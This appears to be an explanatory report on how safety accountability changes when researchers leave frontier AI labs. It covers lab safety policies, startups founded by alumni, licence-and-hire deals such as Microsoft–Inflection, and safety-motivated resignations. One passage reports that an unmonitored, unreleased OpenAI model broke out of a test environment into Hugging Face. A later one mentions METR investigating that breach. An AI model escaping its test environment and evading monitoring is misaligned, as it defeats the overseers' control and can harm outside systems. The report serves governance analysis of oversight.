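# When AI researchers leave large labs: finding and closing gaps in safety accountability

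## What internal safety policies cover, and what changes when people leave

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. Large labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the frontier of capability, govern their riskiest work partly through these policies. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, so it no longer applies to a researcher who resigns and starts a company to continue similar work. Depending on the case, the move can leave the work answerable to nobody outside the team doing it, make no difference to its oversight, or bring it under closer scrutiny than before.

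METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed internal safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve policies had been published, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

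### What a policy contains

Most policies have an "if-then" structure, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls it. If a model acquires a capability that could enable extreme harm, the company adds safeguards. It then uses a second threshold to decide whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

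OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds for biology, for example. A model reaches "High" when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or when it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment with no human involved. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. With the right tools, the model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

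Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices fit the law in California and the European Union, describes the company's process. Staff first run automated tests that serve as proxies for the capability. A low score can help rule the capability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so staff also weigh third-party tests, outside consultations and attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. Two careful people could read the same evidence differently, so the decision may depend on who makes it.

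Some safeguards stop users from misusing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets an exemption from them, and bounties for people who find ways around them. Other safeguards stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include measures against misuse, and eleven include security for weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

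The people who make the final decision work for the company. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trustees must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

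Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and their policies differ on when this use is covered. Anthropic's reports cover an unreleased model if it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models already reported on, including any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's governance framework covers models in external use and "in some cases" internal ones, where the danger is that a model evades human oversight. The difference will matter for new companies, because a research venture may release nothing for years, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover it during that time.

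Every policy in METR's comparison includes a provision for revising it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trustees, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has used this procedure often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, shows that Anthropic went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4, which took effect in July.

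### Whom it binds

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover "Anthropic's models and actions". In the passage METR quotes, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that applies to its own frontier models. OpenAI's governance framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed. All three place duties on a company for what it builds, so none of those duties follow a researcher who resigns.

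Anthropic's policy mentions former employees in one place, where the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. This protects what they may say about Anthropic but places no obligations on what they build next. Former employees also lose access to the channel for current staff, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and have the company investigate them, as it must.

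Technology that leaves under a contract may get a safety check that has no equivalent when someone resigns. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, so someone responsible for safety may look at a licence before Anthropic signs it.

### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions, Mark Bovens gave "accountability", often a loose word of praise, a narrower meaning that an observer can check. An actor, either a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

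Under Bovens's definition, a company that publishes a long safety report nobody in particular has the standing to question is being transparent, which supports accountability but is not enough for it. A company that explains itself only when it chooses to is not accountable either, because it has no obligation to explain. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens defined consequences broadly enough to include a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then acts. Later scholarship, including *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, still divides the relation into explaining, debating and facing consequences.

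Bovens also distinguished accountability from control. Orders, incentives and rules all steer conduct in advance, but they make nobody answerable unless someone can ask afterwards what happened. A safety policy with no one to enforce it steers conduct without making anyone answerable for it.

A forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional body, a parliament or a boss. Bosses matter a great deal here because a research team inside a large lab has several people above it who can demand an explanation, from the safety officer to the board. A team that leaves to found its own company becomes its own management. Unless the founders accept a board or an investor with real power to question them on safety, only forums outside the company remain once they incorporate.

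Bovens described a further difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to say who is responsible, and some of them leave before anyone can see how their decisions turned out. The usual remedy is to hold the organisation itself to account, which works for a model the lab still owns but not for work that has restarted elsewhere under another name.

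From this definition follow four questions to ask of any move:

1. What risky work moved? If a researcher leaves to teach and the lab carries on as before, none did.
2. Who, outside the team, could question that work before the move?
3. Who can question it now?
4. With what consequences, then and now?

An accountability gap exists when work that carries serious risk has moved and nobody outside the team can still both demand an explanation and impose consequences. Suppose five researchers who ran a lab's project on automating AI research resign and restart it in a company they own. At the lab, a safety officer could ask for their test results and the chief executive could stop the project. At the new company, they fill both roles themselves. If no regulator, investor or customer can demand answers and act on them, there is a gap. If the five had taken the project to another large lab instead,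 they would have exchanged one set of overseers for another, and the interesting comparison would be between the two sets.

### What can move, and by which route

The word "departure" runs together four things that can move separately: people, know-how, model weights or code, and legal responsibility.

People are easier to trace than know-how, weights or code, but tracing them is often the least informative, because you cannot tell from a résumé whether someone has resumed the dangerous part of their work. Departing researchers also remember training methods and what failed, and Anthropic reserves the right to redact details of its training methods even in its own Risk Reports. The security measures that METR catalogues protect weights from theft, but they do not stop a former colleague from using what they remember about how the lab produced those weights. When weights or code move, the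 recipient has a working model on the first day, including any dangerous capabilities. A team that takes only know-how must find computing power and train a model again, which takes time and leaves traces.

A lab remains legally responsible for the models it keeps after the researchers who built them leave. Those researchers take on responsibility for new models only if a law covers the company training them, which may depend on the company's size.

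Four routes combine these in different ways:

- In an individual departure, a person leaves a large lab for another employer or for none, taking know-how.
- A new venture is a company founded by people who left a large lab, which the lab does not control.
- A controlled spin-out is a company that a large lab or its parent sets up and continues to control, so that people, code and weights may all move while the parent keeps the power to intervene.
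- In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the startup.

In a licence-and-hire deal, people usually move from the startup to the bigger company, where they may be covered by a stricter policy than the one they left. The startup keeps its technology and its obligations but has fewer people who understand them.

### How much there was to lose

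When a team leaves a lab, a gap in safety accountability may not always open, mainly because the lab's own policy may be so weak that the team had little scrutiny to lose.

Rost (2026) made the case most fully in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing technology, including a sentencing tool used in American courts, medical device regulation and the voluntary commitments of frontier labs, against six requirements drawn from political theory. The possible ratings were strong, adequate, strained and failing, and Rost used Bovens's account of accountability. The labs' commitments did worst, failing four of the six requirements, including accountability. Rost calls them self-referential because the labs define what safety means, choose the tests and interpret the results.

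In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Rost found that this triggered no accountability mechanism. No outside body could require OpenAI to justify the decision or penalize it for a bad one. By contrast, Rost rated accountability for medical devices as strong. An engineer who leaves one American device maker for another is still subject to the same regulator, which can order a recall, while a frontier AI researcher who changes companies has mostly had the company's own policy to rely on.

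Rost acknowledges having both devised the framework and assigned the ratings alone. Six cases also cannot show why the labs scored low, which may be because voluntary schemes are weak, whatever they govern. The finding that labs report on themselves with no external verification is too strong for Anthropic's current policy. Under that policy, the company commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must also obtain a published outside review when a report on its most capable models leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. These reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release.

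California's SB 53 adds a legal duty to comply, but it probably covers less than it first appears to, and the more ambitious promises seem to have the least legal force. OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the document that satisfies the law, and says the *Preparedness Framework* is for practices that go further. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles legal requirements that differ from it in separate documents.

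Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed both weaknesses in a large lab's safety policies and safeguards that a new company might lack. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then announced that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems. A researcher who left in June would have left behind a policy that the company was about to call out of date. Yet OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks, put its largest run on hold and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, though it requires roughly 20%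 more computing. A founder who is short of chips and answers to no one could easily skip that monitoring.

Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk. OpenAI denies this and says that the team still exists and that specialists in each area report to its head of safety (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for biological and cyber risk. The press acted as a kind of forum here, because OpenAI answered within a day, though nothing required it to.

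Companies can also loosen a policy on purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that under its April 2025 revision it might release one that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), thought the new version was better organised but complained that it rarely specified how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

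Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on what its competitors do. If it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A company founded by former Anthropic staff could close that lead, and the promise to delay would then lapse.

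## Establishing who left, what they founded and why

Anyone judging whether a move has left a gap first needs a record of who the founders are and what they did at the old lab, how much money they have raised and from whom, what kind of model they plan to build, and whether the old lab kept a stake or any control. Reporters usually identify the founders and their funding within days. Whether the old lab kept control is harder to establish, but it matters more, because a lab that controls the new company can still question it.

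### The record of one move

Discovery Loop is a good case to practise on because both Google and the new company have published accounts. On August 5, 2026, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years to start a company. Google's account is *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by its chief executive, Pichai, and the outgoing head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis. Dean (2026) gave the new company's account in *Our Seed Round* in December.

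| Item | What Dean or Pichai disclosed | What neither disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google; a team of 43 by December | Which projects the wider team worked on last |
| Money | $1.2 billion in a first round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures | The company's valuation |
| Old lab's stake | Alphabet, Google's parent, invested; Google is also the company's cloud partner | The size of the stake, and any board seat or veto |
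| Technology | The two companies will work together on a research framework for machine-learning systems | Whether Google licensed any code or model weights |
| Planned work | AI for machine learning, science and engineering; more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" so far | Training compute, and the size of any model the company trains |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit | How the directors will weigh safety |

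Pichai called Discovery Loop independent. If he is right, it is a new venture. If Alphabet held enough votes to choose the board, it would be a controlled spin-out, and Alphabet could still demand answers about safety. A shareholder agreement would show which it is, but private companies seldom publish theirs. The amount Alphabet invested would not be enough to tell, because a small shareholder with a contractual veto can have more say than a large one without a veto.

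Official filings supply some of the missing information. An American company that raises money privately normally files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, listing the amount sold and the names of executives and directors. Britain's company register names anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Neither source shows what the company is training.

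Discovery Loop plans improvement loops in which AI agents try to make the company's own models and infrastructure better, and Dean writes that "we're starting to close the loop." This is close to the automated AI research that Anthropic's policy singles out for reporting even before a release. It is less clear whether Google was already doing the same work. According to GeekWire, Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, which suggests that people and know-how moved rather than an existing project. Dean also writes that the team built its own version control, file system, cluster scheduler and coding tools, starting within days of the launch. That is some evidence that the team didn't copy code, and it also shows how fast experienced people can rebuild what they left behind.

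Other parts of the post warrant skepticism. Dean reports that staff are at least ten times as productive as people the founders have seen elsewhere, but does not say which metrics support the figure, and the post is also a recruiting notice.

### How many ventures there are

The two available totals for funding raised by such ventures differ by more than $30 billion. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 companies that have raised a total of $40 billion. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), a census compiled by software from public web pages, lists 51 that had raised a total of about $74 billion by September 3, 2026.

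The definitions explain a good part of the difference. Radical counts "NeoLabs", which it defines as startups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and whose founders typically come from leading AI companies or universities. A professor who has never worked at a large lab can found one. Keenable's software searched for companies in any industry that had more than $10 million in disclosed funding and whose founders had left OpenAI, Google's AI labs, Anthropic, Meta's research lab, xAI or Mistral. The candidates included Living Carbon, which engineers trees.

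Moving the cut-off date by a single quarter could also change the funding total by more than $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. Radical estimates that NeoLabs raised about seven times that amount in the past year and nearly five times that amount in the last two quarters alone, which works out at roughly $37 billion and $26 billion.

Former OpenAI staff also founded Anthropic. Radical excludes it as a frontier lab, a group that has raised nearly $400 billion. Keenable's method note lists Anthropic's $202.7 billion valuation among the figures that the software mistook for funding, along with the valuations of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two startups led by former OpenAI executives. Those two plainly belong in a count of alumni ventures, so Keenable may have rejected Anthropic's valuation and still counted the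 company. Microsoft and Nvidia alone announced $15 billion for Anthropic in late 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, so anyone quoting the $74 billion should first check whether it includes Anthropic.

Radical has a stake in the count being high, since it invests in several of the companies it describes, co-led Discovery Loop's round, and ends its essay by inviting founders to get in touch. Keenable has no such stake, but it generated its census automatically and says the results were not reviewed. The software did get some hard cases right. For example, it distinguished Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised $650 million, from the similarly named Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million.

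Both totals measure the wrong thing for judging safety. Keenable counts a company that designs trees the same as one that builds self-improving AI. Radical's breakdown is more useful. It shows that about $15 billion of the money went to NeoLabs pursuing general intelligence, and it has a category for companies whose models propose and adopt improvements to their own design. A better source than either would start from official filings and give each company one row, with its founders' last jobs, the kind of model, the training compute and who controls the votes. It would also be dated and record people who go back to the large labs.

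*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) comes closest in method, though it had a different aim. It maps about 60 people and 40 organisations, with a link for each job, collaboration or investment, so a reader can follow someone out of a lab and back in. But Fletcher and Khan chose people in leadership roles, so the map cannot show how common any kind of move is.

Sources disagree on how many people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, even though it is the best-known founding. Fletcher and Khan name eight, Radical counts seven, and Fortune (2024) credited two executives. Some of the disagreement is about who counts as a founder and who was only an early colleague, which is worth settling before anyone calculates totals.

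### How Anthropic began

Fletcher and Khan date the group's departure from OpenAI to between December 2020 and February 2021. The group included Dario Amodei, the vice president of research; Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy; Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out "scaling laws" that predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. Fortune attributes the split to a worry that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Axios describes a disagreement over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. Both accounts are secondhand, but they are consistent with each other and with what the founders went on to build.

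No lab had a safety policy when these founders left. Two and a half years later, Anthropic published the first, which other companies copied in outline. The departure also led to a research programme on how to look inside models and work out what they are doing.

It also produced a competitor. Fletcher and Khan argue that Anthropic's success sped up the product race its founders had partly hoped to slow, and that Kaplan's scaling laws came to guide the growth of both companies. Every capable new company, even one whose founders care deeply about safety, also makes it easier for the labs to invoke the clauses in their policies that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's commercial success also influences investors, and Radical calls it and OpenAI the "existence proofs" they cite when they fund the next breakaway.

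Whether the split made AI safer on balance depends on what OpenAI would have done if the group had stayed and kept arguing, and on whether other labs would have written safety policies if Anthropic hadn't gone first. Nobody can observe either. The split will tend to look like a gain to people who think the founders had little influence left at OpenAI, and like a loss to those who think the race is the main danger.

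### People who go back

Thinking Machines Lab began in late 2024, when a second large group left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, led the lab, and Fletcher and Khan list Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Andrew Tulloch, Lilian Weng and John Schulman as the other members of the founding group. Most of them had worked on the last stages of training GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's most advanced models. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion.

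In January 2026, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all returned to OpenAI on the same day. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Murati told staff her startup had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in a memo that OpenAI did not share those concerns, and that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday about possibly leaving and was dismissed two days later. Both companies had a motive for their version, and the public record does not settle which is right.

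The exits probably had more ordinary causes. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that they "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The startup may also have struggled to get enough chips. It had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models. Some staff had been frustrated with its product direction, although the same researcher thought those problems had since eased.

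Tulloch had already gone to Meta, and Weng rejoined OpenAI about a year after the big fundraising, as Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* reported. In all, five of the seven went on to a large lab. By June, Zoph had left OpenAI again, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described the departure as unexplained. Noam Shazeer left Google for the startup Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024 and moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

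A researcher who returns to a large lab is again subject to a large lab's policy and managers, so the gap that opened when they left may close by itself for that person. The venture still has its money and any models it has trained, but fewer people who understand how it trained them. A record of founders can also go out of date in little more than a year. Anyone who judged Thinking Machines in 2026 by its founding team's safety credentials would have given it credit for Weng, who had once run safety systems at OpenAI and had by then returned there.

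Many researchers move directly from one large lab to another, leaving one lab's oversight for the other's. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein shapes, left DeepMind for Anthropic.

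### Why people leave

Economists have studied employees in older industries who left to found rivals. Steven Klepper, who traced the founders of American carmakers and laser manufacturers, found that many had left after managers rejected their ideas or after a fight over who would run the firm. In a model Klepper published with Peter Thompson in 2010, an employee and an employer look at the same market but disagree about the best strategy. The employee leaves once the disagreement is large enough to justify the cost of starting a firm. Nobody in the model has to be dishonest or foolish, and even a well-run company can lose people this way.

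Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, clashed with the company's leaders over research direction before leaving to build models that learn about the physical world. Radical's list of NeoLab strategies shows similar disagreements. Most of the companies on it are betting that the large labs' main method will hit a limit. Some think a model must keep learning after training ends, while others want to replace the usual technique of producing text one piece at a time.

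Fights over control also fit the model. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned five days later. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, left in spring 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Murati and Weng left that autumn. Dean's exit became public on the day Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind and Google made his successor report directly to Pichai. The timing suggests a link, but people who leave after an upheaval may have been planning to go anyway.

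Large labs also now have less room for research that does not feed the next product. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. They described a lab that had neglected coding in 2025, missed several release dates for its best model and then made coding a "big focus". Some worried about losing independence from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. Four people cannot speak for thousands of employees, but competition for chips also pushes large labs toward product work. An established lab has to divide its computing power among research, training its next model and serving customers. Kahn and Goldman point out that a startup with no customers can use most of its chips for research, if it can get them.

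Money draws researchers both to startups and to large labs. A founder gets a large share of a company that may be worth billions on paper, and Axios notes that founders can increasingly sell some of their shares to other investors long before the company is sold or goes public. That weakens the usual reason to stay until then. But established labs can pay large sums in cash, and their shares look safer. DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were "hopping over" to companies that had yet to list on the stock market, hoping to get rich when they did. For much of 2026 that meant OpenAI and Anthropic, so the wish for equity drew people towards large labs at least as much as away from them.

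Investors have made it easy to leave. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and was valued at $32 billion less than a year after that, while it still had no public plan for a product. Radical counts 13 AI model companies in North America and Europe that have raised at least $1 billion at once since the start of 2025, eight of them NeoLabs. Radical reasons that most NeoLabs will not reach the frontier but that a single one that does could pay for the whole portfolio, so investors who think this way are funding attempts to build a frontier model even if nearly all of them fail.

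Some people leave because they are worn out. One DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals. Others leave because they object to what a company does with its models. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over a contract that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Turner had argued against the contract inside the company for months and tried to recruit Dean as an ally.

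### Whether people leave to escape safety rules

A more troubling explanation is that researchers leave because a lab's safety process stops them from doing what they want. The strongest evidence would be a project that a lab's reviewers had blocked or delayed and that the same people then restarted elsewhere without the review. Emails or a pitch to investors might also list freedom from safety checks as an advantage. Without such evidence, a researcher could look for a jump in departures right after a lab tightened its safety policy, concentrated among the people whose work the new rules restricted. A jump across the whole company would point to pay or morale instead.

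Little of this has surfaced. Neither Dean nor Pichai gave safety rules as a reason for Discovery Loop. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan complained about leadership, workload, military contracts and falling behind, and the former OpenAI researcher who explained the Thinking Machines exits talked about pay and products. According to Axios, top researchers choosing where to work weigh money, computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly. Only the last concerns safety, and it is a reason to choose the more careful employer.

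Dean's post contains the closest thing to a hint that people left to escape safety rules. In it he praises "freedom to build things quickly" and the company's "complete control" over how and when its experiments run. Nearly anyone who leaves a company the size of Google to found one with 43 people would write the same, probably with budget meetings in mind, though a reader who already suspects a safety motive could see one here.

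The silence is only weak evidence against the claim. A founder who did want to avoid safety checks would have good reason to hide it from investors and future regulators. The old lab might also keep quiet, since admitting that a project it blocked had restarted elsewhere would embarrass everyone involved. A better reason to doubt the claim is that founders have had few safety checks to escape. If a lab's leaders make the final decision, under a policy they can revise, a senior researcher with their support faces little restriction.

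Researchers' motives for leaving hardly affect whether a gap exists. Five researchers who restart a risky project with nobody to question them create the same gap whether they left for freedom or money. Motives matter more when choosing a remedy. If people leave to avoid rules, tightening the rules only at large labs would push dangerous work towards companies the rules do not cover. If they leave for pay and research freedom, a large lab can be stricter without losing many people over it. The public evidence points more to pay and research freedom, though nobody has tested the question directly.

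### Leaving because safety is too weak

Nearly all the people who cited safety when they quit in 2026 complained of too little caution. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril." CNN (2026) quoted Sharma on how hard it was at the company "to truly let our values govern our actions." Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was also leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research.

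Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September reached far more people. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and told followers on X that both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, PBS reported. At Anthropic, Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and left because of the prospect of AI that improves itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Coxon had therefore helped make models more capable, and was worried about the kind of work that several new ventures are raising money to do.

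Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon quit two months before any of the Anthropic shares would have vested. Leaving then meant giving up a lot of money, which makes the stated motive easier to believe. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A resignation, like the press coverage of OpenAI's preparedness team, can thus prompt companies to respond even when they have no obligation to.

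David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October with an essay in The Atlantic criticising the company's engineering habits. Constantin (2026) summarised the essay in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error," but that this no longer works for systems this capable. Robinson urged safeguards like those at nuclear plants, which have layers of backup and plan slowly so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security around research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

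These cases are evidence against the idea that safety rules drive people out, and some of the people left for jobs that add to outside scrutiny. But the cases don't show what the typical departing researcher thinks, because people who resign in protest are more likely to publish their reasons than people who leave for a better offer.

The clearest case is Benton, who announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Many colleagues feel trapped, Benton says, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton also believes that governments will not find the will to slow AI down, and that outsiders see so little of what happens at the frontier that a company could lose control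 of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety policies against a minimum standard.

On the four questions, this departure looks different from the founding of a company. No risky work moved, and Anthropic is still responsible for the models it kept. METR gained someone who knows how a large lab's safety team operates, when it was already investigating incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face. But METR mostly depends on companies for access, and although it can publish its findings, it cannot fine anyone or halt a release. Anthropic lost a person who could object internally before a model was finished. Benton will know better than most outsiders which questions to ask, but will need Anthropic's cooperation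 to see the evidence that would answer them.

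## Tracing responsibility when a licence and a team move together

Anthropic was still responsible for its models after Benton's move. Responsibility is harder to trace in a licence-and-hire deal, because the people who understand a model may work for one company while another is responsible for it.

### How a deal works: Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, a startup that Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded two years earlier. Inflection trained its own large models and ran Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. Companies rarely publish these contracts, but Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated this deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists five parts of it, with the prices removed.

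| Part of the deal | What it did | Effect on who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Almost all of Inflection's staff joined Microsoft, with Suleyman as chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan as its chief scientist | The people best able to explain Inflection's models now reported to Microsoft |
| Licence | Microsoft paid to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood that day; Inflection could still license it to others | Each company answers for what it builds with the technology |
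| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders accepted payment to give up any claim over the hiring | Neither could later sue Microsoft for taking the team |
| Credit | Microsoft enlarged a line of credit and lifted limits on how Inflection could spend it | Inflection could keep running, partly on Microsoft's money |
| Transition support | Some former staff gave Inflection engineering help for a limited time | Inflection could consult people who knew its models, but only for a while |

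Inflection kept its products and ownership of its technology. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the deal, and turned towards selling models to businesses. Pi stayed online. In August, Inflection limited how many messages free users could send, to save computing power, and said it would let users export their data.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection was not an option because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or another trademark. That is a plausible commercial reason, but this choice also left behind the part of the business that dealt with the public. If Microsoft had bought Inflection outright, anyone with a complaint about Pi would have been dealing with a Microsoft subsidiary.

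If Pi had given someone dangerous medical advice that April, Inflection, which ran Pi, would have had to answer for it. But nearly everyone who had trained the model worked at Microsoft by then. The transition agreement let Inflection call on some of them for help but gave Pi's users no right to question them.

Inflection's safety commitments apparently stayed with the company too. The CMA's list of agreements includes no safety terms, though the CMA cut much of the detail before publishing it. In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that promised the White House they would test their models before release. In May 2024, two months after losing most of its staff, it was one of sixteen that promised in Seoul to write a frontier safety policy. METR's comparison covers twelve such policies, none of them Inflection's. There may have been little for a policy to cover, since a company's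 promises about frontier models lapse in practice, without being broken, if it stops training them.

The team probably came under more oversight at Microsoft, which had made the same two sets of promises as Inflection and whose policy is among METR's twelve. Any loss of oversight was at Inflection, where the promises still stood but most of the people who would have carried them out had left.

### The chatbot Google would not release

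People fear that when a lab holds back a product on safety grounds, the team will leave and release something similar. Character.AI is the closest public case, and the lab its founders had left later licensed its technology and hired them back.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on conversational AI at Google, where De Freitas led the team behind LaMDA, a model trained on dialogue. According to Fortune (2025), they left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed. The original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) quotes a press report that Google had turned down an earlier version because it "didn't meet the company's AI principles around safety and fairness." Google had no frontier safety policy then, but its reviewers could still stop a launch by applying these general principles.

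The two founded Character.AI that November and released their chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Users talked to "characters", such as a figure from a television series or a supposed therapist. Until August 2024, app stores listed the app as suitable for children as young as 12. In May 2023, Character.AI began buying computing power from Google, which also received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

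On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced a deal with Google worth $2.7 billion. Google took a non-exclusive licence to its language model, rehired both founders along with several key employees, and gave up the note. Other companies could in theory have licensed the model too, but the defendants told the court in April 2025 that only Google had a licence. According to press reports cited in the complaint, Character.AI stopped building its own models and began adapting open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama.

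Shazeer later said that Character.AI bought back all its outstanding shares around the time he left. If so, its outside investors left at about the same time as its founders, and the company may have lost overseers as well as expertise.

### Whether the founders left to escape Google's rules

Character.AI looks like a blocked project that its developers restarted elsewhere to avoid safety checks. Its founders dispute this, and no court has ruled on it.

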